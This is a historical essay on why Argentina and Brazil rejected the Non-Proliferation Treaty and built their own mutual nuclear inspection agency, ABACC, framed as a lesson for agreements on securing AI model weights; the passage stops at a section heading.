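# Nuclear inspection between Argentina and Brazil, and what it offers for AI security agreements

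## Why Argentina and Brazil refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is a small international body in Rio de Janeiro that Argentina and Brazil founded in 1991. Its Argentine inspectors check nuclear material in Brazil, and its Brazilian inspectors check it in Argentina. For more than twenty years before that, both governments had rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main global agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, arguing that it gave a few strong states rights it denied to everyone else. A similar dispute may arise over artificial intelligence. An AI model is made up of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Governments that fear such theft may want every country with advanced models to guard the weights to an agreed standard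 and prove that it does. Countries that came late to the technology could well find that demand unequal, as Argentina and Brazil found the NPT. Argentina and Brazil are among the few states whose record can help show whether such countries would accept inspection more readily from a country with the same duties and rights.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and safeguards

A nuclear explosive needs processed uranium or plutonium, because neither occurs in nature in a usable form. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises that share, and an operator who can enrich uranium for a power station can, with more stages or more time, enrich it for a bomb. The other route starts with used reactor fuel, in which some of the uranium has turned into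 plutonium. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then go back into a reactor or into a weapon. A country that has mastered either technique is closer to a bomb, even if it has not built one, and outsiders cannot tell from the plant alone what its owners intend.

Safeguards are measures for checking whether nuclear material declared for peaceful use has been diverted to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, applies them worldwide. As in an audit, the operator keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors cannot stop a government from diverting material, but they can make it likely that other governments find out in time to react.

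The older type of IAEA inspection agreement, based on the circular INFCIRC/66, covers single items, such as a reactor bought abroad, its fuel and the plutonium it produces. Sellers usually required such an agreement as a condition of the sale. A government could honour all its agreements of this type and still run an uninspected plant of its own design. The later type, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s for members of the NPT, covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. Argentina and Brazil accepted the first type for what they imported. They refused the second until 1991, and then accepted it only in a form of their own.

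### A treaty with two classes of member

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Those five keep their weapons and promise not to help others get any. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive (Article II), and they must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material to verify this (Article III), a requirement that does not apply to the five. In exchange, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) and promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI), though the treaty sets no deadline for this and provides for no inspections to check it.

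The treaty is unequal because it gives some states permanent rights that it denies to others. The dispute in 1968 was over whether this inequality mattered more than what the treaty would achieve.

Brazil stated its terms before there was a treaty to sign. The head of a Brazilian delegation, Sette Camara (1966), accepted in *Extracts from the Speech delivered by the Leader of the Brazilian Delegation* that nuclear and non-nuclear states had different responsibilities, but he rejected a system that rested only on renunciation by states without the bomb. The foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, took the same position in May 1968, when the draft treaty came before the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. He asked the nuclear powers to promise formally not to use their weapons against countries that gave theirs up, and called this the indispensable counterpart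 of what those countries were conceding. Mexican diplomats collected extracts from the debate, which are now in the Wilson Center's *Compilation of Comments on the Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1968). The NPT contains no such promise, although the United States and Britain had already signed one to Latin America.

### The charge that the treaty froze world power

João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a career diplomat, made the best-known statement of the Brazilian objection. He was foreign minister in 1963 and 1964, led Brazil's mission to the United Nations from 1968 to 1971, and then became ambassador in Washington, according to a biographical note to Araújo Castro's *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*. He served both the civilian government that the army overthrew in 1964 and the generals who followed, which suggests that the objection was widely held in Brazilian diplomacy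 and was more than an excuse made by the military. In June 1971 he lectured on it to a visiting class from Brazil's war college, and the lecture became an article in English, Araujo Castro's *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (1972).

He based his argument on two dates. On 24 October 1945 the UN Charter came into force and gave five states permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council. On 1 January 1967 the NPT's list of legitimate nuclear powers closed. He told his audience that both dates were arbitrary, and that each fixed a ranking of countries at a moment that suited those at the top. He thought the NPT went further than the Charter, because the Charter limited its privileges to peace and security, while the NPT extended privilege to science and technology. He considered economic and scientific strength part of power, so he saw a freeze on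 nuclear technology as a freeze on development. He expected Brazil, which was growing fast, to lose more by it than almost any other country.

He also objected to the reasoning he saw behind the treaty, which classed strong countries as adult and responsible and weak countries as neither. He saw no evidence in history that power makes a state prudent.

Araújo Castro also objected to the procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union permanently chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva. By his count, the committee had produced only two vague paragraphs of a preamble on general disarmament in nine years, yet it had finished the NPT. A speaker in the First Committee later in 1968, very probably Brazil's, made the same criticism. According to the United Nations record, the speaker found it sad that the committee moved quickly only when the purpose was "disarming nations which were already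 disarmed". Argentine diplomats used the phrase too. Araújo Castro was also wary of handing such questions to committees of experts because, in his experience, they often ended up defending the interests of the industrialised countries. His concern is relevant when technicians propose to take the politics out of inspection.

In the lecture, he also said nobody doubted that real progress between states would require reciprocal concessions of sovereignty. He wanted independence to come first, and he thought Brazil should concede nothing until it felt strong enough. But his objection, like Sette Câmara's five years earlier, was to one-sided concessions. That left room for an agreement like the one Brazil made with Argentina in 1991, under which both countries accepted inspections.

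Argentina raised similar objections but put more emphasis on research. Its delegate José María Ruda objected in May 1968 that the draft restricted non-nuclear states in an entire field of research, the study of explosions for peaceful purposes. According to the Argentine diplomat Rodrigo Mallea in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*, both foreign ministries considered the treaty discriminatory, because it drew a legal line between states that had nuclear weapons and states that did not, and ineffective, because it would not bring disarmament. The two governments had coordinated for some time. In January 1968 their foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting non-proliferation, provided that it did not restrict any form of peaceful nuclear energy. The heads of the two atomic energy commissions exchanged visits in 1967 and 1968, and Oscar Quihillalt, who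 headed the Argentine commission, wrote to his foreign minister about a possible common front in international bodies. A draft cooperation agreement was circulating in Buenos Aires that year.

Mallea argues that this shared outlook, formed in the 1960s and 1970s, was the origin of ABACC. He is an Argentine diplomat writing about a success of Argentine diplomacy, which may colour his account, and disliking the same treaty is a much smaller step than letting a neighbour's inspectors into one's nuclear plants. Still, the early contacts are evidence against the view that the two countries were enemies who had to be talked out of an arms race.

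### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Argentina and Brazil claimed the right to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers were seriously studying how to use nuclear charges to dig canals and open mines, and the IAEA sponsored publications on the subject. Under the NPT, only the nuclear-weapon states may carry out such explosions, which they can do as a service to others. According to Mallea, Argentina and Brazil objected mainly as a matter of right, because they held that any country could develop a peaceful use of the atom if the nuclear powers could. Brazil told the IAEA General Conference in 1968 that countries interested in such explosions had quite legitimate motives, and said it resisted comprehensive safeguards because it wanted to remove obstacles of any kind to its peaceful programme.

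Both governments could cite the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states had concluded in Mexico City in February 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. Article 18 of the treaty allows peaceful nuclear explosions under international observation. Magalhães Pinto read it as plainly permitting them, whether a country used its own devices or a partner's. Mexico, the treaty's chief sponsor, disagreed. The Brazilian and Mexican delegations argued over the article at a meeting of non-aligned countries in November 1967, according to a secret record held by the Wilson Center (1967). Article 18 mentions devices similar to those used in weapons, which supports Brazil's reading, but it also makes any explosion subject to the articles that ban nuclear weapons, which supports Mexico's. On Mexico's reading, a state would first have to show that its device was not a weapon.

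Nobody had shown how to tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon. El Salvador's delegate told the First Committee it was fully proven that the technology for peaceful explosives also allows a state to build weapons. General Burns of Canada concluded that every nuclear explosive device had to count as a weapon, or the NPT would have no effect. Ireland's delegate, Cremin, conceded to the objectors that non-nuclear states would lose something if economic development came to depend on such explosions. He added that Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco could take full effect once someone learned to tell a peaceful device from a warhead.

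The treaty's defenders were right that a peaceful nuclear explosive could also serve as a weapon, as India, Brazil's ally on this issue, later showed. The record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament shows that at Geneva in 1967 the Brazilian delegate welcomed India's complete agreement with his country on the freedom of peaceful nuclear development. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it a peaceful test, but few governments outside India were reassured. Argentina and Brazil gave up their own claim to a right to peaceful nuclear explosions in 1991.

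### What the defenders answered on fairness

The charge of discrimination was harder to answer, and the better replies made little attempt to refute it. They were that a world of five nuclear powers, however unfair, was safer than a world of twenty, and that countries without the bomb would benefit first because their neighbours would be giving it up too. Ireland, rather than a superpower, had proposed the idea of a non-proliferation treaty, at the United Nations in the late 1950s. Niger's delegate thanked the Irish for it in the debate of June 1968, though he had many reservations about the resulting treaty.

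The sponsors also made some concessions on technology. Speaking for them on 29 May, Finland's Max Jakobson offered added wording on the right to peaceful nuclear energy and on access to materials, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1576th Meeting*. On security guarantees, Burns explained that the nuclear powers could hardly promise never to strike a non-nuclear country allied to a rival nuclear power, though he thought a zone like Latin America might be different. The committee's Swedish rapporteur hoped the treaty would be a bridge to arms control and nuclear disarmament.

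On 10 June the committee approved the text by 92 votes to 4, with 22 abstentions. The United Nations' *1672a sesión plenaria* (1968) records some of the doubters' objections two days later. Niger would not endorse without reservation a treaty it had not helped draft. France, one of the five privileged states, announced that it would not sign but would behave as if it had. Its delegate argued that the real problem was how to get rid of nuclear weapons, and that confirming the monopoly of the states that held them did not address it.

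More than half a century later, the nuclear-weapon states have cut their stockpiles from the Cold War peak, but none of the five has given up its weapons. Araújo Castro was largely right about that. The treaty's defenders argued that a state is safer when its neighbour is bound, and that argument still holds because it never depended on the five disarming. Argentina and Brazil were each the neighbour that mattered to the other, so in principle they could get that benefit through a bargain with each other, without the NPT. Such a bargain could meet the 1968 objections about who inspects whom and on what terms, but not the objection about disarmament, because it would not affect the great powers' arsenals.

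### Tlatelolco, signed but not in force

Neither Argentina nor Brazil was fully bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco before the 1990s, even though it gives every Latin American party the same duties. This suggests that inequality was not their only objection to the NPT. Both countries had signed Tlatelolco in 1967, and Brazil was one of the five countries whose joint declaration of April 1963 began the negotiations, as *Revisitando a adesão ao TNP* (2019) notes.

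Argentina did not ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. Brazil ratified it early, and Magalhães Pinto cited this in New York as evidence of good faith. But under Article 28 the treaty takes effect only when certain conditions are met, including ratification by every state in the region and adherence by the outside powers to two protocols. One protocol covers countries such as France and the Netherlands that hold territory in the region. The other commits the nuclear powers to respect the zone and not to attack its members with nuclear weapons. A state may waive these conditions and take on the duties at once, as most of the region did, but Brazil and Chile declined to. Cuba stayed out of the treaty for decades, so the conditions remained unmet and the ban did not yet apply to Brazil, even though Brazil had ratified it.

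The governments had reasons for this, though it was perhaps also partly a legal trick. Mallea mentions two reservations, one about the reach of the treaty's safeguards and one about outside powers that had not effectively committed themselves to the protocols. The second is again a demand for reciprocity. Both governments also disliked the provision for special inspections at the request of another member, which they thought more likely to start disputes than to settle them. Their consent therefore depended not only on the agreement being between equals, but also on the terms of inspection and the conduct of outside powers.

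### The two programmes to 1983

Argentina and Brazil kept building reactors while they argued against the treaty. Argentina chose heavy-water reactors that run on natural uranium, first Atucha I from West Germany and then a Canadian design, so its power stations would not need enriched fuel from abroad. Brazil bought a 624-megawatt reactor from the American company Westinghouse for a site at Angra dos Reis, on the coast between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. That reactor needs enriched uranium, and some Brazilian scientists and officers had been warning since the 1950s against depending on other countries for it.

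In June 1975 Brazil signed what the press called the deal of the century with West Germany. The deal called for eight reactors of 1,300 megawatts by 1990, at about 10 billion dollars, but none was running by then. It also included the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil accepted unusually strict safeguards on everything that came with the deal, but the timing was poor. India had tested a nuclear device a year earlier, and nuclear exporters had begun to meet as the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on tighter rules. Canada reopened its contracts with Argentina, and the United States worked to stop the German deal. After Washington objected to centrifuges, the Germans offered Brazil the jet nozzle, an untried enrichment process that failed.

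The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 turned the pressure into law. It required any country that bought American nuclear material or technology to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, as the NPT did, even if the country had not joined the treaty. Mallea writes that the act threatened the fuel supply of Argentina's research reactors and Brazil's power plant, and that it left the two countries with a true dilemma. They could keep the position they had defended in public for a decade only by losing a market their programmes could not do without.

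They refused, and towards the end of the 1970s each separately decided to develop the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle in secret. How far the American law caused this is debatable. Admiral Álvaro Alberto, the founder of Brazil's nuclear programme, was already buying German centrifuges in the 1950s, and Argentina's choice of natural uranium shows an early desire for self-sufficiency. Denial seems to have strengthened an existing ambition, and it gave supporters of that ambition a good argument at home.

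From about 1979, Brazil's armed services ran their own nuclear projects, which became known as the parallel programme. The navy worked on centrifuges, officially to fuel a submarine. The army planned a graphite reactor that would burn natural uranium; it made little economic sense, but it could have produced plutonium. The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers. None of these projects was under IAEA safeguards, but they broke no agreement, because Brazil's agreements followed INFCIRC/66 and covered only imported items, while the projects were home-grown.

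The purpose of the programmes remains disputed. President Ernesto Geisel reportedly told his National Security Council that Brazil did not intend to build nuclear weapons but should keep the option. A secret council paper from November 1984 lists producing nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes as one aim of the parallel programme, and a later congressional inquiry reported that an air force institute had designed two devices. No public document yet shows that either government ordered a weapon. The claim to peaceful explosions makes the record harder to interpret, because preparing for a peaceful explosion also prepares a state to build a weapon. The diplomats may have sincerely objected to the treaty as discriminatory, but their position also suited the officers who wanted to keep the weapons option.

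Argentina revealed its secret nuclear work first. In November 1983, a few weeks before handing power to an elected president, the military junta announced that Argentine scientists had mastered uranium enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, in the Patagonian province of Río Negro. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers again and again, with slightly more of the lighter uranium-235 getting through each time. The Foreign Ministry had prepared careful messages to assure other governments that the purpose was peaceful. Mallea concedes that doubts remained at home and abroad. The IAEA could not settle them because its inspectors had no right to enter the plant.

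## From rivalry to site visits, 1980 to 1990

Argentina and Brazil could not make a nuclear agreement until they settled a dispute over the Paraná River, because Brazil's President Geisel wanted that resolved first. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu hydroelectric dam a few kilometres upstream of Argentina, which feared for its river ports and for a dam it planned at Corpus. Some Argentines imagined Brazil releasing water from Itaipu to flood the plains below. In October 1979 the three countries agreed on terms that allowed both dams to work. Geisel's successor, General João Figueiredo, had lived in Argentina as a boy while his father was in exile there. In May 1980 he became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935, and during the visit he signed the two countries' first nuclear cooperation agreement.

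### What the generals agreed in 1980

Much of what historians know about the next ten years comes from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where researchers questioned seven retired diplomats and officials about declassified cables. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) edited the transcript, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. They caution that the witnesses tended to remember cooperation as smoother than the cables show. Diplomats in both countries have a reason to describe cooperation that way, because they cite its success when resisting outside demands.

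Roberto Ornstein, a retired naval captain who handled international affairs at the Argentine atomic energy commission, described four industrial deals that came with the agreement, two of which worked. Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium, which Brazil repaid with a little extra as interest. A Brazilian company, Nuclep, made the base of the pressure vessel for Argentina's Atucha II reactor, after the Argentines had pressed Siemens, the German builder, to give up its own plans for the part. The other two deals failed. Argentina's method of processing uranium ore did not suit the Brazilian deposit, and Argentine geologists told the buyers so. Argentina also hoped to supply metal tubes for the Angra reactor's fuel, but nobody had consulted Furnas, the utility that ran the reactor, which preferred its existing supplier.

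The 1980 agreement gave officials a reason to meet and a few contracts to carry out, but neither government told the other about its secret work on enrichment. Even Ornstein, a childhood friend of Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who headed the Argentine commission, learned of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant only when Castro Madero decided to involve him. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* therefore gives the agreement too much credit when it traces the two countries' knowledge of each other's programmes back to it.

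Castro Madero was thinking mainly of outsiders. According to Ornstein, he expected American pressure to grow and other Western suppliers to follow. He thought that if Argentina and Brazil could convince each other that neither had a military programme, the rest of the world might believe it too. Parts of both armies resisted the agreement, and the two presidents, both generals, overruled them.

### The Falklands war and the first advance notice

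In April 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, and by June Britain had retaken them. Brazil had not condoned the invasion, but it supported Argentina's claim to the islands. American support for Britain convinced Brazilian officials that South American states would have to rely more on themselves. The war could have badly damaged nuclear cooperation. After the defeat some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons would help to secure the islands, and Mallea and colleagues could not establish how Brazil would have reacted if those officers had got their way. But the defeat had also ruined the officers' standing at home, and in October 1983 Argentines elected a civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín.

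The outgoing junta announced its success at Pilcaniyeu the following month, after Alfonsín declined its offer to let him make the announcement himself. Before the announcement, Reynaldo Bignone, the last military president, wrote to Figueiredo with the news, and Brazil heard before the United States did. Ornstein recalled that the Argentines had earlier given the American embassy's nuclear attaché a false tour, with everything camouflaged, and that the attaché lost his post over it.

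The letter was a courtesy, and Brazil could not check what was in it. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then a young diplomat on the staff of Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that officials in Brasília were surprised. Their concern faded when a colleague at the embassy in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on a large scale. Brazil's own analysis therefore reassured it at least as much as the letter did. Brazil also stepped up its own enrichment work, and by then it had eight centrifuges running.

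### The inspections Brazil turned down in 1985

Brazil made the next proposal in 1984, when Roberto Abdenur, an aide to the foreign minister, informally suggested that the two countries jointly renounce the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which they had defended since the 1960s. According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, Abdenur and his Argentine counterpart agreed on a declaration for their presidents' next meeting, despite doubts among officials about the timing and about how others might later interpret it. Alfonsín and Figueiredo never held that meeting, and Abdenur's ministry found no support for the idea elsewhere in the Brazilian government.

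In March 1985 Brazil's generals handed power to a civilian, José Sarney, whom Congress had elected vice-president. He took office because the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, was dying. Argentina soon made a bolder offer. A foreign ministry memorandum of 13 May, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, proposed mutual safeguards as well as the renunciation of explosions. Argentina wanted each country to be sure that the other was not about to make a nuclear explosive. It also wanted to protect both countries' industrial secrets and bring their nuclear industries together.

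The idea of mutual inspection had come from an American congressman eight years earlier. In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican from Illinois, travelled to both capitals to suggest that the two countries inspect each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the plan at once. Argentina, then under military rule, was interested and repeatedly raised similar ideas with Brazil in the following years.

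Two incidents in 1985 showed why Argentina might want such a system. Around the end of August, the Brazilian press reported that the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, favoured developing a bomb, and the Argentine ambassador asked to see the foreign minister about it. On 10 October a Brazilian military aircraft on its way to Chile left its route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

Alfonsín and Sarney first met on 29 and 30 November 1985, at Foz do Iguaçu on the border. Alfonsín asked to see the Itaipu dam, and Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, thought the gesture did much to create confidence. Alfonsín got less than he wanted on inspections. An October draft in the Wilson Center archive (1985) would have committed the presidents to "a system of mutual guarantees" covering nuclear materials, equipment and facilities in both countries. The phrase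 is missing from the signed declaration, which the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, Muñiz and Maciel (1986), circulated with their *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives*. Instead, the presidents set up a working group of diplomats and nuclear officials, to meet within 120 days, and vaguely instructed it to create mechanisms to protect peace, security and development in the region.

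Brazil had practical reasons to resist mutual inspection. Its foreign ministry's briefing paper for the meeting advised against it and acknowledged that Argentina was ahead in nuclear technology. Brazil had not yet announced any success with enrichment. Sarney, whom voters had not directly elected, also depended on the goodwill of the armed forces, which ran the secret projects that inspectors would want to see.

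### Shafts, letters and presidential visits

In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon state of Pará, to test nuclear explosives. The Brazilian government gave Argentina an unsigned note saying the shafts were for nuclear waste. Saracho said that relations were good at the time and Argentina asked for nothing more. Ornstein recalled some bewilderment but no great concern. But experts and officials at an earlier meeting, in 1996, had remembered the episode as a serious worry for governments and scientists on both sides. Brazil's explanation was doubtful, but the Argentines had no means of testing it and chose to protect the relationship instead of pressing the point.

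Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney visited in July 1987. In the Viedma declaration that followed, the presidents promised to reduce the secrecy around their nuclear programmes. In September Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín that Brazil had mastered enrichment, before he told the public. He was returning the courtesy Argentina had shown Brazil in 1983. "It was as if we had tied the game," Ricupero said. He thought the achievement made further concessions easier at home, where the nuclear establishment had been reluctant to stop while Argentina was ahead.

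In April 1988 Alfonsín visited Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in the state of São Paulo. Sarney had opened it to him against the advice of Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, who correctly feared that one visit would lead to demands for more. In the Iperó declaration the presidents turned their working group into a Permanent Committee, which was to meet every 120 days, alternating between the two countries. In November Sarney went to Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, where Argentina was developing reprocessing, and the two presidents signed another declaration there. Technicians from each country also visited the other's plants.

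The presidential visits did not prove to either country that the other had diverted no nuclear material, because the presidents did not weigh uranium or check accounts, and their hosts decided what they saw. But each government had shown its neighbour a sensitive plant that was closed to the IAEA. This made it harder for officials in either country to argue that the neighbour must be kept out on principle.

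### From visits to a common system

Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. Opposition candidates then won the presidency in both countries, Carlos Menem in Argentina in 1989 and Fernando Collor in Brazil a few months later. Nuclear cooperation sped up, although some foreign observers had expected it to suffer. In September 1990 Collor sealed one of the Cachimbo shafts in front of the press and told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions.

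On 28 November 1990 he and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu and approved the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC), a shared set of rules for tracking nuclear material. The text, which Vázquez and Sardenberg (1990) sent to the United Nations as *Declaración sobre Política Nuclear Común Argentino-Brasileña*, applied the system to all nuclear activities in both countries. In the first stage, the two governments had 45 days to exchange lists of all their nuclear facilities and declarations of the material they held. In the same period they were to carry out the first reciprocal inspections, limited to each country's central records, and present their system of records and reports to the IAEA. They would then negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA and, once they had it, take steps to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for both countries.

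Argentina thus got in 1990 roughly what it had asked for in 1985. The Permanent Committee that Alfonsín and Sarney had created drew up the rules, so Menem and Collor could approve a system that was already designed. They wrote the system into a treaty the following year.

### Why it happened when it did

The dates only partly support the many accounts that credit the return of civilian rule. Military governments signed the 1980 agreement, gave the advance notice of 1983 and in 1984 proposed renouncing nuclear explosions, but none let the other country into an enrichment plant. Civilian presidents had reasons to go further. Alfonsín wanted to show that Argentina had broken with the dictatorship, and in February 1984 his foreign ministry took over nuclear diplomacy from the atomic energy commission. Sarney could use his meetings with Alfonsín to assert his authority over programmes that the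 armed services treated as their own.

Mallea and colleagues also stress the personal trust between Alfonsín and Sarney. The evidence for this is thinner, since it comes largely from the presidents' own advisers, and Ricupero admitted that the two had no common language and were only occasionally in touch. Trust may help explain why Alfonsín kept asking for inspections after Brazil had refused, but it did not persuade Sarney to accept them in 1985.

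Economic troubles probably mattered more towards the end. Both countries had heavy debts and high inflation, and their finance ministries had come to believe that the nuclear programmes strained the budget and deterred foreign investors. Spektor (2015) notes in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that Menem considered privatising a large part of the Argentine programme and that Collor tried to draw private firms into Brazil's. These pressures help explain why two presidents from rival parties finished their predecessors' work. They explain less about the 1980 agreement, made when both governments were still expanding their secret projects.

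American pressure had contradictory effects. According to Ornstein, Argentina began work at Pilcaniyeu because the United States had refused to supply enriched uranium for its research reactors and for one it was building in Peru. The refusals also gave Argentina and Brazil a common opponent. An article in Americas Quarterly (2015) argues that both governments found the refusals more threatening than each other's nuclear programmes. The United States later supported bilateral inspection and helped pay to train experts from both countries in accounting for nuclear material.

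Outside pressure also helps explain why Argentina and Brazil moved from declarations to binding rules. García Montes (2024), in *Proceso de cooperación nuclear Argentina-Brasil*, drawing on the Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales, writes that other governments welcomed the rapprochement but thought it depended too heavily on two presidents who would soon leave office. Informal mutual control was easy to break, and some wondered whether the two countries might build a bomb together. Only a formal system with a role for the IAEA could address that suspicion.

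Luers, in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, credits a community of experts with a founding influence on ABACC and with the design of its inspections. The experts knew and liked each other. Ornstein compared their rivalry to sport, and admitted that Argentina had won the race for Latin America's first research reactor by inaugurating it before the tests were finished. He also said that after an agreement was reached, the diplomats worked together better than the technical people did. Friendship among the experts did not lead to the disclosure of the secret plants, and in 1988 the head of Brazil's nuclear commission opposed the reciprocal visit. The scientists may have reduced fear and worked out the details, but politicians had to decide to open the plants to visits.

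The remaining explanation is the resentment of outside controls that the two countries had shared since the debates over the NPT. Since 1962 they had taken turns in a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and Castro Neves described them as "sitting side by side on the defendants' bench". This resentment better explains why the two governments chose mutual inspections than why the breakthroughs came in 1987 and 1990, which it cannot explain because it had lasted for decades. They needed to reassure outsiders without accepting a treaty they had called discriminatory, and inspections by an equal offered a way to do it.

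### Was there an arms race to end?

How much credit ABACC deserves depends partly on how dangerous the rivalry was. Spektor divides scholars into two camps. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan see a security dilemma, in which each country develops a capability as insurance against the other and so gives the other more reason to do the same. In this view, Argentina, weakened by war and economic decline, sought an agreement before Brazil pulled further ahead. James Doyle, John Redick and others argue that the two countries distrusted each other but never feared a nuclear attack enough to start this cycle.

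Some evidence supports the first view. Each country's armed forces had plans for a war with the other. Ornstein once commanded the Brazilian side in an Argentine naval exercise and was ordered to sink the Argentine navy. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, a former Brazilian foreign minister, remembered Argentina's 1978 announcement that it would build the Ezeiza reprocessing plant as perhaps the most anxious moment in the relationship. The flight over Pilcaniyeu, the army minister's reported remarks and Brazil's faster work on enrichment after 1983 also support this view.

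The alarms did not last, often for technical reasons. Castro Neves said that Brazilian technicians visited Ezeiza and found the plant too small to be a threat. Ornstein noted that Argentina could not freely reprocess the fuel from its power reactors, because the fuel was under IAEA safeguards and reprocessing it needed German or Canadian consent. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the two countries had a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one.

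Their conclusion is persuasive about what happened, though it relies on retired officials who had reason to play down old fears. It is less secure about what might have happened, and Mallea and colleagues do not claim to know how Brazil would have responded if Pilcaniyeu had been able to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Carlos Feu Alvim, ABACC's first Brazilian Secretary, and Leonam dos Santos Guimarães argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012 that a Brazilian move towards a weapon would have drawn Argentina or another neighbour into a race. That can be true even if no race had begun, because both countries were acquiring the means to make weapons material and Brazil had drilled shafts whose purpose Argentina could not verify.

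We therefore can't credit ABACC with stopping a race to the bomb. The two governments had calmed their worst suspicions through letters, visits and their own intelligence before ABACC existed. But it could protect against a change of mind, because a later president or a secretive armed service would find it harder to hide a weapons project from inspectors than from a visiting head of state. Argentina and Brazil were also an easier case than many, since each worried more about the United States than about the other. Mallea and colleagues leave open whether countries that regard each other as enemies could take the same steps.

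## Equal control over a shared agency

On 18 July 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, the foreign ministers of Brazil and Argentina, Francisco Rezek and Guido Di Tella, signed the treaty that created ABACC. Diplomats call the treaty the Bilateral Agreement. According to the nuclear-energy website ENULA, officials drafted it in the Permanent Committee that Alfonsín and Sarney had set up three years earlier. Both congresses approved it, and it came into force on 12 December. The text, in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2000), has 22 short articles and a technical annex. More than half of the articles deal with how two governments could run one inspectorate when neither would let the other be in charge, a problem that the visits of the 1980s had never raised.

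### What each country gave up and what it kept

In Article I both countries promise to use the nuclear material and facilities under their control only for peaceful purposes. They may not make, test, acquire or use nuclear weapons, or receive or store anyone else's. Each must also prevent such acts on its territory, so a president could not excuse a bomb project by saying that a branch of the military had hidden it from him.

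The same article also bans peaceful nuclear explosions, on the ground that nobody can yet tell a peaceful device from a weapon, but the ban holds only "for as long as this technical limitation remains". The two governments gave up the explosions but kept the principle that one would be legitimate if anybody could prove it was peaceful. A country that declared the problem solved would still have to convince its neighbour or be accused of breaking the agreement. The condition lost most of its practical value when Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, because the NPT bans such devices unconditionally.

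Article II protects the right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". The wording closely follows Article IV of the NPT, but Argentina and Brazil added that each country keeps its industrial, technological and trade secrets. Unlike the parties to the NPT, the two countries have identical duties. They repeated "without discrimination" in the preamble of the Quadripartite Agreement, the safeguards agreement that they and ABACC signed with the IAEA in December 1991. That preamble, reproduced in ABACC's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, also records that the two states asked for IAEA safeguards voluntarily.

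Article III allows either country to use nuclear energy to propel vehicles, including submarines, and the treaty classes this as a peaceful use. Both countries have the same right, but it mattered more to Brazil, whose navy had justified its centrifuges by the need to fuel a submarine. While nuclear material is used for propulsion, ABACC suspends inspections of it and the owner need not report on it. ABACC still registers the material's total quantity and composition, and it resumes inspections when the material is no longer used for propulsion.

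Everything else comes under inspection. Article IV places all nuclear material in all nuclear activities under the SCCC, the common accounting rules the presidents had approved in 1990. Brazil's armed services would therefore have to report the uranium in their home-grown plants, which no IAEA agreement had covered, to a body that was half Argentine.

### Two members from each country

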